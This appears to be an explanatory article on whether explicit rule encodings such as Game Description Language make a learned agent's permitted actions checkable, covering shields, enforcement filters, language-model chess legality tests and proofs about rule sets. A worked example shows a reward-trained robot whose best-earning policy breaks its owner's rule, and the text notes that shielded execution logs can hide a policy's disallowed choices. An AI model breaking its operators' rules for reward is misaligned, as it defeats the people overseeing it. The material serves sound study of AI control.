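# Can explicit rule encodings make a learned agent's permitted actions checkable?

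## What would it mean for an agent's permitted actions to be checkable?

A rule encoding is a machine-readable statement, in logic or code, of which actions an agent may take in which situations. An agent here is anything that observes its surroundings and acts on them, such as a chess program, a delivery robot or a language model that books flights. Some of the best-developed rule encodings come from general game playing, a branch of artificial intelligence in which a program receives the rules of a game it may never have encountered and must play it without human help. The rules are written in Game Description Language (GDL), a logic-programming language for describing a game's players, legal moves, state changes, endings and payoffs. The program derives its permitted actions from this description. Researchers at Stanford University started a project on such programs in 2005, and an annual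 competition ran until 2016.

Many of today's agents instead get their behaviour from training on rewards or on large amounts of text. Rules may still apply to them, such as the laws of chess or a bank's limits on transfers, but nothing guarantees that the agent learned those rules in training. Whether a written rule still lets anyone check the agent's actions depends on what "check" means, and the word has at least four meanings, which take a few terms to distinguish.

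### States, actions and policies

The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives the example of a robot that collects empty soda cans in an office. The state, which is the description of the situation on which the agent acts, is the robot's battery charge, high or low. The robot has three actions: search for cans, wait for someone to bring one, or return to its base and recharge. Searching sometimes drains a high battery to low, and sometimes drains a low battery completely, so that somebody has to rescue the robot. The robot receives a reward of 1 for each can and −3 for each rescue.

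A Markov decision process (MDP) is a model of this kind, with a set of states, a set A of actions and, for every state s and action a, a probability P(s′ | s, a) for each next state s′. It usually also includes a reward. "Markov" means that these probabilities depend only on the present state and action. A run of the agent produces a trace, which is the sequence of states and actions s₀, a₀, s₁, a₁ and so on. The history h is the trace up to the present. The agent chooses its actions using a function called the policy, π. For each state s, a deterministic policy returns one action π(s), while a stochastic policy returns a probability π(a | s) for each action a.

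Suppose the robot's owner forbids searching on a low charge to prevent further rescues. If L(s) is the set of permitted actions in state s, the rule gives L(high) = {search, wait, recharge} and L(low) = {wait, recharge}.

Sometimes the present situation does not determine the permitted set. Castling in chess moves the king and a rook together. Under the International Chess Federation's *Laws of Chess* (FIDE, 2026), a player loses the right to castle once the king has moved, and cannot castle with a rook that has moved. Two boards can therefore look identical while castling is legal on only one of them. Plaat (2020) points out in *Learning to Play* that rules against repetition, such as the ko rule in Go, also require memory. The permitted set then depends on the history, and the notation becomes L(h). The usual solution is to add the relevant history to the state, for instance as a marker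 that the king has moved. This works as long as someone knew in advance which facts to record.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) follows a convention in which each state has a set of "enabled" actions and a policy must put probability 1 on that set. If "enabled" meant "permitted", no policy could break a rule, by definition, and there would be nothing to check. That may suit a board game on a screen that accepts only legal moves, but the can-collecting robot can drive off on a low charge even when a rule forbids it. In what follows, the policy therefore chooses from all of A, and L(s) is a separate set with which to compare the choice.

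### Permitted, wise and safe

The textbook gives its robot no recharge action when the charge is high, because recharging then would always be foolish. This is harmless in a toy example, but it confuses permitted actions, which the rules allow, with wise ones, which serve the agent's goal. FIDE states the goal of chess, checkmate, in a separate article from the rules on how the pieces move.

*Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess* (Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker, 2026) includes a position that shows the difference between a legal move and a good one. White's king is in check, and White has a pawn one step from promotion. The chess engine Stockfish recommends a king move, after which Black cannot stop the pawn. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI language model, proposed promoting the pawn at once, which is illegal because it ignores the check. GPT-5,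 given a moderate amount of reasoning, proposed capturing a piece on d6 with the knight. That move is legal but loses, because Black's queen gives check from f2 and the pawn never promotes.

Pleiss and colleagues measured how much each move lost, in hundredths of a pawn, and capped the loss at 1,000. Illegal moves got the full 1,000 and the legal knight capture got 992, so the scores barely distinguish an illegal move from a very bad legal one. The study's baseline picks at random from the list of legal moves, so it never breaks the rules but plays without any strategy. Pleiss and colleagues treat legality as different in kind from move quality, since the rules are the same in every position and applying them takes no strategic judgement.

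Many rules concern a whole run rather than a single move. *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples: the water in a tank never falls below one litre, and a valve, once open, stays open for at least three seconds. Both are safety properties, meaning that every violation is visible in some finite part of the log. Once the tank has dropped to half a litre, the log up to that moment shows the violation, and no later event can undo it. "The robot eventually finds a can" is instead a liveness property, because no finite log can show that it has been violated.

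"The battery never runs flat" is a safety property too, and the owner's ban on low-charge searches is one way to ensure it. The ban works only because, in the textbook's model, a search that begins on a high charge never empties the battery. With a worn-out battery, the same ban would no longer be enough. Alshiekh and colleagues give the similar example of a car heading towards a cliff. It has to brake well before the edge, so the permitted actions at each moment depend on how the car responds to the brakes. Deriving a set L(s) from a rule about outcomes therefore requires some description of the environment.

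### Behaviour derived from rules and behaviour learned from data

Under the GDL rule for marking a cell in tic-tac-toe, a player may mark a cell if it is blank and it is that player's turn. A general game player applies the rule to the current board to get a list of legal moves, then searches the list for a good one. Even if the search is poor, the list follows from the rules by inference, so anyone with the same rules and board can derive the same list.

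Reinforcement learning, which is training by reward, has no such step unless somebody builds it in. Training adjusts the policy towards whatever earned more reward, and the form of the resulting policy affects how it can be checked. Plaat distinguishes functions written as program code, functions stored as a lookup table, and functions that a neural network approximates with a list of numerical weights. A person can read the code or go through a small table line by line, but a network's individual weights need not correspond to any rule. A network also has far fewer weights than there are states, so it has to generalise to states that were not in its training, assigning them to "some (hopefully appropriate) value or class", in Plaat's words.

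The robot example shows how reward can train a policy to break a rule. Suppose, for illustration, that a completed search brings in two cans on average, waiting brings in half a can, and a rescue carries a penalty of 3. Searching on a high charge drains the battery to low half the time, and searching on a low charge empties it one time in ten. Searching on low then earns an average of 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 3 = 1.5 per step. A robot that always searches spends five steps in six on a low charge and averages about 1.58 per step. A robot that follows the owner's rule, searching on high and recharging on low, averages about 1.33. The policy that earns the most reward therefore breaks the rule, and it needs a rescue about once in twelve steps. The owner could make following the rule more rewarding by raising the rescue penalty above 6, but the robot's obedience would then depend on the values of a few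 numbers, and the rule itself would still not be written anywhere.

Training on text leaves the rules just as implicit. A chess language model trained on game records has to infer which moves are legal "solely from statistical patterns over game transcripts" (*Mixture of Masters*, 2026), and it can produce illegal moves when a position departs from those patterns.

Real systems often combine derived and learned parts, which makes it easy to credit the wrong one. Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that learned by playing against itself, made no illegal moves in the 1,500 positions that Pleiss and colleagues tried. But its neural network guides a search that considers only moves from a conventional legal-move generator, so the result is evidence about the generator and very little evidence about what the network would do alone.

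### Four claims in one word

Someone who calls an agent's permitted actions checkable may be asserting any of these:

1. The rules match what their author meant.
2. The rules decide, for any state (or history) and any action, whether the action is permitted.
3. Every action that the agent actually executes is permitted.
4. The policy would choose only permitted actions if nothing stopped it.

Only review and testing can support the claim that the rules match what their author meant, because the encoding doesn't contain that meaning. Someone who knows what was intended has to read the rules and try them on cases with known answers. For example, a chess encoding might allow castling whenever the king and rook are on their original squares and the usual conditions on the squares between them are met. It would match FIDE's official rules in most games, but it would wrongly allow castling after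 the king had moved and returned, and a tester would find the fault only by trying such a game. The robot's owner has no official text to compare the rules with, only a wish not to be bothered by rescues.

Whether the rules decide every case depends on what can be inferred from them. The robot's rule covers two charge levels and three actions, so a person can list all six cases. Chess has about 10⁴³ positions, by the mathematician Claude Shannon's estimate, so the answer for each has to be derived from general rules when it is needed. The faulty castling rule gives a definite answer in every case, though the answer is sometimes wrong. It is also common for a rule to express exactly what its owner wants but leave cases undecided, as "Don't go searching when the battery is getting a bit low" may do for many charge levels. The answer also has to follow from information the checker has, and a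 photograph of a chessboard does not show whether White may still castle.

Enforcement can ensure that every executed action is permitted by placing a check between the policy and the world that blocks all other actions. *Game Arena* (2026), a platform on which language models play games against one another, does this for chess. The model gets the position and the move history but no list of legal moves. If it proposes an illegal move, the software keeps the move off the board, replies only that it is invalid, and allows up to three retries. If those also fail, the model loses the game.

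Enforcement is attractive because it requires little knowledge of the policy. Alshiekh and colleagues use a shield, a component that blocks or replaces actions after which a violation could no longer be ruled out. Their guarantee depends on the form of the learner's inputs and outputs, but not on its inner workings. It also depends on the description of the environment. *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (2026), for example, calls the shielded agent's decisions safe "within the assumed model". Even without enforcement, a complete log of a finished run can be used to determine whether the actions in that run were permitted, but not whether those in the next run will be.

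The claim about the unaided policy is much harder to establish. π(s) must belong to L(s) in every state the agent could reach, and a stochastic policy must assign all its probability to actions in L(s). *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) uses separate symbols for the policy, π, and the shielded policy, π∇. The two differ exactly where π picks a disallowed action. Every action π∇ executes can therefore be allowed even if π picks disallowed actions in half the states, and a log that records only executed actions would not reveal this.

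Testing π directly is better, but a test covers only the states in the sample, and the results can depend heavily on which states are chosen. Pleiss and colleagues asked language models for moves in 500 well-known positions and in 500 with pieces scattered at random, with the models' reasoning at its lowest setting. Google's Gemini 3 Flash proposed illegal moves in 0.2% of the well-known positions and 51.6% of the scattered ones. The rates for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 were 2.2% and 72.0%, although some of its failures were malformed answers. More reasoning helps a good deal, but GPT-5 at a moderate setting still proposed illegal moves in more than 10% of the scattered positions. Someone who tested only well-known positions would have badly underestimated how often these models propose illegal moves. Even 500 legal moves in a row would not have shown that a model's moves are legal in the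 remaining positions, so the claim, taken strictly, needs a proof over all states.

Neither enforcement nor proof checks whether the encoding is correct. A filter that used the faulty castling rule would allow the wrong move, and a proof of compliance with that rule could certify a policy that plays it.

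## How do logical rules determine the legal moves of a game?

A GDL description is a list of facts and if-then rules. A move is legal when the description and the current position together imply that the move is legal. Eight keywords have the same meaning in every game, and the game's author chooses all the other words. Terms that begin with a capital letter are variables.

| Keyword | Meaning | Example from tic-tac-toe |
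| --- | --- | --- |
| `role(P)` | P is a player | `role(x)` |
| `init(F)` | F holds at the start | `init(control(x))`: X moves first |
| `true(F)` | F holds now | `true(cell(2,2,x))`: X has the centre |
| `legal(P,M)` | P may make move M now | `legal(x,mark(1,1))` |
| `does(P,M)` | P makes move M now | `does(x,mark(1,1))` |
| `next(F)` | F will hold after this step | `next(control(o))` |
| `terminal` | the game is over | |
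| `goal(P,N)` | P's payoff is N, from 0 to 100 | `goal(x,100)` |

Words such as `cell`, `control` and `mark` get their meaning only from the rules that contain them, and competition organisers often scramble them so that programs can rely only on the rules. *New Trends in General Game Playing* (Thielscher, 2009) shows tic-tac-toe as a program might receive it, with `thuis` (Dutch for "at home") in place of `cell` and `fiets` ("bicycle") in place of `control`. A program that reasons from the rules plays the scrambled game exactly as it would the original.

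A state is the set of facts that hold at one moment. In tic-tac-toe it has ten members, one for the contents of each cell and one for whose turn it is. Nine cells with three possible contents give 3⁹ = 19,683 boards, including many that no game can reach, so even here a table of legal moves would be long. Three rules replace it. They follow Strass (2024), in *Game Description Language*, with some of the names changed:

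```
legal(P, mark(R, C)) <= true(cell(R, C, blank)) & true(control(P))
legal(x, noop)       <= true(control(o))
legal(o, noop)       <= true(control(x))
```

Here `<=` means "if" and `&` means "and". The first rule lets a player mark a blank cell on that player's turn. The other two give a waiting player a move that does nothing, because in GDL all players move at every step.

To find the legal moves in a state S, a program adds `true(F)` to the rules for each fact F in S, then collects every `legal(P, M)` that follows. With G for the rules and Sᵗʳᵘᵉ for the added facts, player P's permitted actions are

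L_P(S) = {M : G ∪ Sᵗʳᵘᵉ ⊢ legal(P, M)},

where ⊢ means that the right-hand side follows from the left. Ruan and Thielscher (2014), in *Logical-Epistemic Foundations of General Game Descriptions*, define legality in this way. A definition was needed because the language's 2006 specification had explained the keywords only informally, according to *Specifying Multiagent Environments in the Game Description Language*. With a formal one, two programmers who disagree about a move have something to settle the matter.

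### What happens when nothing follows

In ordinary logic, a statement that nobody can prove from the given facts may still be true. GDL treats it as false, a convention with the name closed-world assumption. "Not", which GDL writes as `~`, then means that a derivation fails. The rules for the end of a drawn game rely on this:

```
open     <= true(cell(R, C, blank))
terminal <= ~open
```

On a full board there is no blank cell, so `open` does not follow. It therefore counts as false, and `terminal` follows.

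Any move the rules do not make legal is therefore illegal. This is the main reason a GDL description decides every case. If someone writing a chess description forgets en passant, a special pawn capture, the description forbids that capture, and the program's output looks the same as if the writer had meant to forbid it.

Failure to derive something is a usable answer only if the attempt ends and everyone who makes it gets the same result. GDL secures both by restricting what an author may write. Consider a game with these two rules:

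```
legal(x, left)  <= ~legal(x, right)
legal(x, right) <= ~legal(x, left)
```

Suppose one rule makes moving left legal if moving right is illegal, and another makes moving right legal if moving left is illegal. These rules are consistent with either move being the legal one and don't determine which. GDL excludes such descriptions by requiring them to be stratified, which means that no predicate may depend on its own negation, directly or through other rules. A program can then work in layers, as Strass explains. It first derives everything that involves no negation, then whatever depends on the absence of something in a finished layer. In tic-tac-toe, it finishes deriving `open` before it starts on `terminal`.

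Every variable in a rule must also appear in at least one condition without a "not". Without this restriction, an author could write `legal(P, mark(R, C)) <= ~true(cell(R, C, x))`. Nothing would then limit R and C to rows and columns, so `mark(blank, o)` would be a legal move.

Recursion can also run forever. Under the rule `number(succ(N)) <= number(N)`, the successor of any number is also a number, so starting from zero the rule generates numbers without end. GDL allows this rule only with an added condition that restricts N to a finite list and does not itself depend on `number`.

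The keywords are also restricted. For example, `legal` may not depend on `does`, so a player's legal moves are determined before anyone moves. Ruan and Thielscher note that a description that meets all these conditions has exactly one model (one set of true statements), and that this model is finite. A program can therefore always determine whether a given move is legal in a given state.

A game description can satisfy all of these restrictions and still leave a player with no legal move before the game ends. The competition therefore separately required that every player have a legal move in every unfinished position. Proving that a game meets this requirement takes other methods.

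### A game of tic-tac-toe, derived

Suppose that X has marked the centre and O the middle of the top row:

```
.  O  .
.  X  .
.  .  .
```

The state contains `cell(2,2,x)`, `cell(1,2,o)`, seven facts for the blank cells and `control(x)`. The rule for marking needs a player whose turn it is, and only X qualifies. It also needs a blank cell, and there are seven. X's legal moves are therefore

{mark(1,1), mark(1,3), mark(2,1), mark(2,3), mark(3,1), mark(3,2), mark(3,3)}.

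X may not pass, since that would require `control(o)`. O's only legal move is `noop`.

The derivation that determines whether a move is legal also explains the result. Marking the top-left corner is legal for X because `cell(1,1,blank)` and `control(x)` are both in the state, which anyone can confirm by checking one rule and two facts. X cannot mark the top middle because `cell(1,2,blank)` is missing. O cannot mark the top-left corner, even though it is blank, because `control(o)` is missing.

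Explaining why a move is illegal generally takes more work than explaining why one is legal, because the explanation must show that every rule that might have allowed the move fails. Tic-tac-toe has only one such rule, but chess may have several, some of which depend on further rules about check. The explanation is still a finite list of failed conditions, and a second program can verify it without relying on the program that produced it.

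Now let X mark the top-left corner while O does nothing. The program adds `does(x, mark(1,1))` and `does(o, noop)` to the state and derives everything that will hold next:

```
next(cell(R, C, P))     <= does(P, mark(R, C)) & true(cell(R, C, blank))
next(cell(R, C, M))     <= true(cell(R, C, M)) & distinct(M, blank)
next(cell(R, C, blank)) <= true(cell(R, C, blank)) & does(P, mark(I, J))
                           & distinct(R, I)
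next(cell(R, C, blank)) <= true(cell(R, C, blank)) & does(P, mark(I, J))
                           & distinct(C, J)
next(control(o))        <= true(control(x))
next(control(x))        <= true(control(o))
```

The first rule yields `cell(1,1,x)`. The second uses `distinct`, a built-in test that two terms differ, to keep the two older marks. The next two keep a cell blank if its row or column differs from the new mark's, which covers the six remaining blank cells. The new state again has ten facts. The turn passes to O, who has six cells to choose from.

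In GDL, nothing carries over from one state to the next unless a rule makes it do so. Without the second rule, the centre and the top middle would now have no contents, not even a blank. Nobody could mark them again, and X's mark in the centre could never count towards a line.

Say that O now marks the bottom-right corner to block the diagonal. X marks the left cell of the middle row, which threatens both that row and the left column. O can block only one of them and chooses the row, so X takes the bottom-left corner:

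```
X  O  .
X  X  O
X  .  O
```

Three X's in the left column give `line(x)`, and `terminal` follows from it. Under Strass's payoff rules, X gets 100 points and O gets 0 if X has a line and O does not. If neither player has a line, both get 50. `goal(x,50)` therefore follows even on the empty board, but a payoff counts only once `terminal` also follows.

### Playing a game from its rules alone

At the start of a match, a server sends each player program the complete game description, the role it will play and two time limits. In the match in Thielscher's tutorial, the programs have 1,800 seconds to study the rules and 45 seconds for each move. After every step, the server sends every player's move to the programs, and each program updates its state using the `next` rules.

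The basic player in the tutorial consists of a reasoner and a search procedure. The reasoner uses a compiled version of the game description to list the legal moves, compute the next state, and determine whether the game is over and, if so, the payoffs. The search procedure uses these results to choose a move. For basic GDL, Schiffel and Thielscher (2014) write in *Representing and Reasoning About the Rules of General Games With Imperfect Information* that a simple inference engine in the style of Prolog, an older logic-programming language, is enough to compute every player's legal moves and keep track of the state.

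Choosing a good move is harder, because the program receives the game only a few minutes before play and nobody can prepare a strategy for it. Some programs used rules of thumb, such as preferring positions with many legal moves. Thielscher warns that this can backfire, citing the checkers variant from the 2006 final, in which captures were compulsory. Monte Carlo tree search does not need such rules of thumb. The program plays many random games from the current position to the end, taking each move from the reasoner's list. It then scores each candidate move by the average payoff of the games that began with it.

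Spreading these simulated games evenly would waste time on bad moves, while always simulating the current favourite could overlook a better one. A common compromise, UCT (Upper Confidence bounds applied to Trees), simulates next the move i with the highest value of

vᵢ + C √(log n / nᵢ),

where vᵢ is the move's average payoff so far, nᵢ the number of simulations it has had, n the total number, and C a constant that sets how much to explore. One of Thielscher's diagrams has 60 simulations over three moves. The first move has had 4 and averages 20 points, the second has had 24 and averages 65, and the third has had 32 and averages 80. With C = 40 the scores are about 60, 82 and 94, so the favourite gets the next simulation. With C = 100 they are about 121, 106 and 116, and the neglected first move gets it.

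The program compares only moves on the list, whatever the value of C and however weak the search. Its policy therefore satisfies π(s) ∈ L(s) by construction, without a filter or tests of its play.

The program can output an illegal move only if the reasoner or the code around it has a fault. Perhaps the most likely fault is misapplying a `next` rule. The program then has the wrong position, and even if it applies the `legal` rules correctly, it lists the moves for that position instead of the one on the board. A bug in the compiled rules, or in the code that sends the chosen move, could also produce an illegal move.

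The server guards against such faults by keeping its own state and checking the moves it receives. In the 2005 competition, it picked an arbitrary legal move for any player that missed the deadline, and game servers commonly do the same when a player submits an illegal move. This lets the match continue, whereas Game Arena declares the game lost after repeated illegal proposals. Both approaches keep illegal moves off the board only if the server's own reasoner is correct.

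### Hidden cards, dice and knowledge

Basic GDL covers finite games without chance in which every player knows the full position. *A General Game Description Language for Incomplete Information Games* (Thielscher, 2010) extends it to games such as poker and backgammon by adding two keywords. The extended language is called GDL-II. The first keyword, `random`, names a special player that picks among its legal moves with equal probability, so dealing a card can be written as an ordinary move. A coin that lands heads one time in three can be written as three legal moves for `random`, two of which produce tails. The second keyword, `sees(P, I)`, gives player P the information I. Players no longer learn each other's moves automatically and receive only the information that the `sees` rules provide.

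Hidden information makes it less obvious what "legal" should mean. Schiffel and Thielscher describe a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the other's marks. In the earlier position, with X in the centre, O in the top middle and X to move, the ordinary rule gives X seven legal moves, but X cannot work out which seven without knowing where O is. If the server sent X the list, it would reveal O's position.

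The description therefore lets a player try any cell except those it owns and those it has already tried. X now has eight legal moves, including the top middle. A separate predicate, `validmove`, tests whether the cell is really blank, so a legal move can still fail. If X tries the top middle, the board stays as it is, the description records the attempt, and X learns that it is still X's turn. X can infer that O has the cell, and seven legal moves remain.

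The syntactic restrictions do not guarantee that players can tell which moves are legal. In general, a GDL-II player has to consider every history that fits what it has done and seen, and it can be sure that a move is legal only if the move is legal in all of them. The server has the full state, so it can run the same simple derivation as before. Schiffel and Thielscher translate GDL-II into the situation calculus, a logic for actions and their effects, so that players can do the harder reasoning. They prove that the translation yields correct conclusions about what each player knows.

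Some rules refer directly to what players know. Ruan and Thielscher proved that a GDL-II game can produce any finite pattern of who knows what, but GDL-II rules cannot refer to that pattern. In *GDL-III*, Thielscher (2017) added the keyword `knows` so that rules could do so. His main example is the muddy children puzzle. In a version with two children, Ann and Bob, at least one has a muddy forehead, and each sees only the other's forehead. A child may say "Yes" only when that child knows that he or she is muddy, and otherwise may say only "No".

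Suppose Ann and Bob are both muddy. After looking at each other, neither can tell whether they are muddy themselves, so "No" is the only legal answer for both. If Bob had been clean, Ann would have known that she was muddy and would have had to answer "Yes". Bob can therefore infer from her "No" that he is muddy, and Ann can infer the same about herself from his. At the next turn, "Yes" is the only legal answer for both. The legal moves change even though the mud does not, because the earlier answers change what the children know.

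Thielscher proved that no algorithm can determine for every GDL-III game whether it ends, even though each game has finitely many positions. His proof uses players' knowledge about each other's knowledge, which can grow without limit, to simulate the memory of an arbitrary computer program. The legal moves after any particular history are still computable, because there are only finitely many histories of the same length to compare. A checker can therefore determine whether the next move is legal even when it can't determine whether the game will end.

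The approach also works outside games. Thielscher's 2009 tutorial encodes a sealed-bid auction in a related language for markets. The market accepts bids at time 1, and at time 2 the market maker may award the sale only to the best bid. A program can derive that permission the same way it derives the right to mark a cell.

### Faster languages

A player that relies on simulated games has to derive the legal moves at every step of each simulation, so slow reasoning weakens its play. Miernik, Szykuła and colleagues (2026), in *Regular Games*, give this as one reason GDL lost popularity. The other is that GDL has no built-in boards or arithmetic, so a game's author has to define everything from scratch, and descriptions of complicated games are long and take a lot of computation to reason with.

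Later languages dealt with this in different ways. Ludii, a system for encoding traditional strategy games from throughout history, builds common game concepts into its language. This keeps descriptions short and lets its developers optimise each concept separately, but the language has a few thousand keywords and runs only inside Ludii's own software. Regular Boardgames (RBG) instead uses a small language for board games that compiles into fast C++ code. It is about ten times faster than Ludii, according to Miernik and colleagues, but its descriptions of complex games such as chess are long and slow to compile.

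The Regular Games system describes a game as a graph. Each edge carries an instruction, such as comparing two values, changing a value or adding a label to the move. To list the legal moves, a program starts at the current point in the graph and follows every path on which all the comparisons succeed, until an instruction passes the turn to another player. The labels along each path make up a move. In tic-tac-toe, one such path would select a cell, check that it is blank, add labels for its row and column, place the mark and pass the turn.

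Authors can write games in a more readable language that the system translates into this graph. Miernik and colleagues compare description lengths only in general terms, but they measure graph sizes. Automatic simplification removes 47% of the nodes and 41% of the edges from games written in the readable language, and over 72% and 66% from games translated from RBG.

They measured speed as the number of random games that each system could play per second on the same computer:

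| Game | Regular Games | RBG | Ludii |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Chess | 1,572 | 995 | 113 |
| Connect Four | 1,297,176 | 914,514 | 55,858 |
| Reversi | 28,445 | 19,838 | 1,497 |
| Hex (11×11) | 23,535 | 22,441 | 11,024 |
| Gomoku | 26,126 | 22,458 | 19,603 |

Miernik and colleagues report that Regular Games is typically 10 to 20 times as fast as Ludii. Chess and Reversi are in that range, though Ludii's chess rules differ slightly from theirs. For Gomoku, Regular Games is only about a third faster. Speed also depends on how the author writes the rules. A Reversi description that they translated automatically from RBG ran at 2,249 games per second in Regular Games, less than a tenth of the speed of the one in the readable language. The comparison includes no GDL reasoner, but Miernik and colleagues report that Ludii is faster than the fastest GDL reasoner.

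The speed comes with weaker guarantees about the rules. GDL restricts the form of a description, so a program can check the restrictions by reading the text. Together, they ensure that each combination of moves leads to exactly one next state. In Regular Games, that property depends on how the game unfolds, and a description can violate it without any visible fault. Checking this property and deciding whether the first player has any legal move are both EXPSPACE-complete, which means that in the worst case they can take memory exponential in the length of the description. Ordinary games are far from this worst case, as the chess figure shows, but an author who wants the guarantee has to establish it separately.

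There is also more software to trust, because a compiler now rewrites the graph many times between the author's rules and the list of moves. After each rewrite it checks, among other things, that types match and that the graph is still connected, but these checks do not establish that the legal moves are the same as before. Miernik and colleagues label one of the rewrites, which reorders conditions, as unsafe because it can change the meaning of the game. If a rewrite did change the rules, a player that takes its moves from the compiled program would follow the changed rules. Comparing the program's lists of legal moves with those of a slow, literal interpreter on a sample of positions would catch some of these errors, but not necessarily all.

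## How can one tell that the rules say what was meant?

A rule set can satisfy every restriction of GDL and still describe the wrong game. Haufe, Schiffel and Thielscher report in *Automated Verification of State Sequence Invariants in General Game Playing* that this happened at the 2006 competition, where the organisers' description of Othello had a fault in the rule for ending the game. No one noticed the fault until programs began to play.

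Haufe and colleagues illustrate the fault with the board game Quarto, but it works equally well in tic-tac-toe. In the rules above, `open` holds if some cell is blank, and the game is over if `open` does not follow. Suppose an author drops `open` and writes a single rule instead:

```
terminal <= ~true(cell(R, C, blank)) & index(R) & index(C)
```

Here `index` holds for the numbers 1, 2 and 3. A GDL rule applies as soon as any values of its variables satisfy it, so this one ends the game when at least one cell is not blank, although it looks as if it ends the game only when all the cells are filled. Once X marks a cell, `terminal` holds. Neither player has a line, so both get 50 points and every game is a draw after one move.

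### Proving properties of a rule set

An author cannot give a program the intended game, but can write down statements that should be true of it. Three such statements apply to almost any game: every player has a legal move in every unfinished position (playability), every game ends, and each player can win. The broken tic-tac-toe is playable, because its only unfinished position is the empty board, and it always ends. But neither player can win, because nobody ever completes a line. Its rules also violate a more specific statement, that the game is not over if there is a blank cell and no completed line.

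For a game as small as tic-tac-toe, a program can check such a statement by visiting every position that play can reach. Chess has far too many positions for that. Haufe and colleagues use induction instead. To prove that a statement φ holds in every reachable position, it is enough to prove two things:

- φ holds in the initial position S₀.
- If φ holds in an unfinished position S, it also holds in every position S′ that a legal joint move produces from S.

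The rules guarantee, for example, that exactly one player has the turn in every position. The game starts with `control(x)` and not `control(o)`. Whenever a position contains `control(x)` but not `control(o)`, the rules give `next(control(o))` and not `next(control(x))`, which would require `control(o)`. The same argument applies with the players swapped, so every later position also contains exactly one of the two, and the proof does not involve the board.

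Each cell should contain exactly one of blank, X or O. The proofs of other statements rely on this one, which can be proved by induction. It is true of the empty board. If it is true of a position where exactly one player has the turn, that player marks one blank cell. The marked cell then contains only that player's mark, because the rules that keep a cell blank apply only to cells whose row or column differs from the marked cell's. Every other cell keeps its content, so the statement is also true of the next position.

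Without the helper, the induction step would fail. A position could contain both `control(x)` and `control(o)` and still have one content in each cell. Both players could then mark the top-left corner at once, leaving it with an X and an O. No real game reaches such a position, but the step covers every position that fits its assumptions.

Playability now follows. An unfinished position has a blank cell, because otherwise the game would be over. The player whose turn it is can mark that cell, and the other player can pass.

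Haufe and colleagues automated this kind of proof with answer set programming, a form of logic programming in which a solver finds sets of facts that satisfy a list of rules. Their software writes two programs for each statement. The solver uses the first to search for a way the statement could fail at the start, and the second to search for a position where the statement holds and a legal joint move after which it fails. If neither program has a solution, the statement is true in every reachable position.

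The induction step starts from any combination of facts. Tic-tac-toe has 29 possible facts (three contents for each of nine cells, and two for the turn), which gives about 537 million combinations, most of them nonsense. The software therefore proves simple statements first, such as the one about turns, and uses them to exclude nonsense from later proofs. If the solver still finds a counterexample, the statement remains undecided, because the counterexample may be a position that no game reaches.

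They tried the method on 19 games from past competitions, stopping any attempt that took more than 100 seconds. It proved playability for nine games, left nine undecided and ran out of time on checkers. The times below cover playability together with a second property, that at most one player has a choice of moves in any position:

| Game | Playable | One player chooses at a time | Seconds |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
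| Tic-tac-toe | proved | proved | 0.19 |
| Chinese checkers | proved | proved | 1.27 |
| Othello (2007 version) | proved | proved | 1.55 |
| Connect Four | undecided | proved | 0.24 |
| Quarto | undecided | proved | 9.09 |
| Checkers | no result | no result | over 100 |

The "undecided" result for Connect Four almost certainly comes from positions that never arise, because players can always move until the board is full. Checkers fails for a different reason, the number of move combinations. A simple move consists of a piece type, a starting square and a destination, which gives 4 × 8⁴ = 16,384 combinations, although only a few hundred are possible moves. Double and triple jumps add many more combinations.

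A rule's phrasing can determine how much help a proof needs. Thielscher's *Translating General Game Descriptions into an Action Language* gives a version of tic-tac-toe in which X may pass whenever X does not have the turn. In the version above, X may pass whenever O has the turn. The two rules agree in every real game, but in an unreachable position where nobody has the turn, Thielscher's rule lets both players pass, while the other leaves both without a legal move. As long as a full board ends the game, Thielscher's version is playable in every position, so the proof does not need the statement about turns.

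The order of proof also matters. The method ignores runs in which a player gets stuck, because such a run has no next position to examine. Haufe and colleagues show how this can mislead with a game whose only player is stuck after one move. If an author tries to prove playability together with a statement about the next position, the combined statement counts as true in the stuck position, even though playability is false there. An author should therefore prove playability on its own, with helpers that look at most one step ahead, before relying on it elsewhere.

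### Does the game end, and can everyone win?

Each step in tic-tac-toe uses up one of the nine blank cells, and the game ends when none remain, so no game lasts more than nine steps. In chess, by contrast, players can move their pieces back and forth without using anything up. The usual remedy in GDL is a step counter, a fact whose value increases by one at each step and which ends the game when it reaches a fixed limit. The counter makes it trivial to prove that the game ends, but it is also a new rule, and a limit set too low will cut short games that ought to continue.

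Without a counter, there may be no general way to tell whether play reaches a given position. GDL's restriction on recursion limits what can follow within one position, but not what can build up from one position to the next. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a rule that moves a machine's head one place along a tape at each step, so the number for its place grows without end. With rules like this, an author can describe any Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, as a game, and no algorithm can answer the question for all such games.

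Bonnet and Saffidine, in *On the Complexity of General Game Playing*, close this gap with a stricter restriction that also applies across steps. It makes the questions decidable, though answering them may take a great deal of computation. Whether a GDL-III game ends is undecidable, as the previous section described, and this does not depend on the gap. Thielscher notes, however, that a step counter guarantees an ending in GDL-III too.

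The statement "X can win" has a weak and a strong sense. In the weak sense, it means that some sequence of legal moves ends with X winning. One finished game is enough to prove this, such as the game in the previous section where X completed the left column. In the strong sense, it means that X has a strategy that wins whatever O does, and neither player has such a strategy in tic-tac-toe.

Bonnet and Saffidine worked out how hard it is in the worst case to decide whether a player can force a win. If everyone cooperates, the players amount to a single agent, so their results for one player correspond to the weak reading:

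| Kind of description | One player | With opponents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Few variables, lasting changes | NP | PSPACE |
| Few variables | PSPACE | EXPTIME |
| Lasting changes | NEXPTIME | EXPSPACE |
| Any description under the stricter restriction | EXPSPACE | 2EXPTIME |
| Full GDL | undecidable | undecidable |

"Few variables" means that the number of variables stays fixed as the game grows, for example to a larger board. "Lasting changes" means that all but a fixed number of facts never change back once they change, as when a player marks a cell in tic-tac-toe. The classes get harder down the table. A program can check a proposed solution to an NP problem in time that grows polynomially with the size of the description, while solving a 2EXPTIME problem can take time that grows as an exponential of an exponential.

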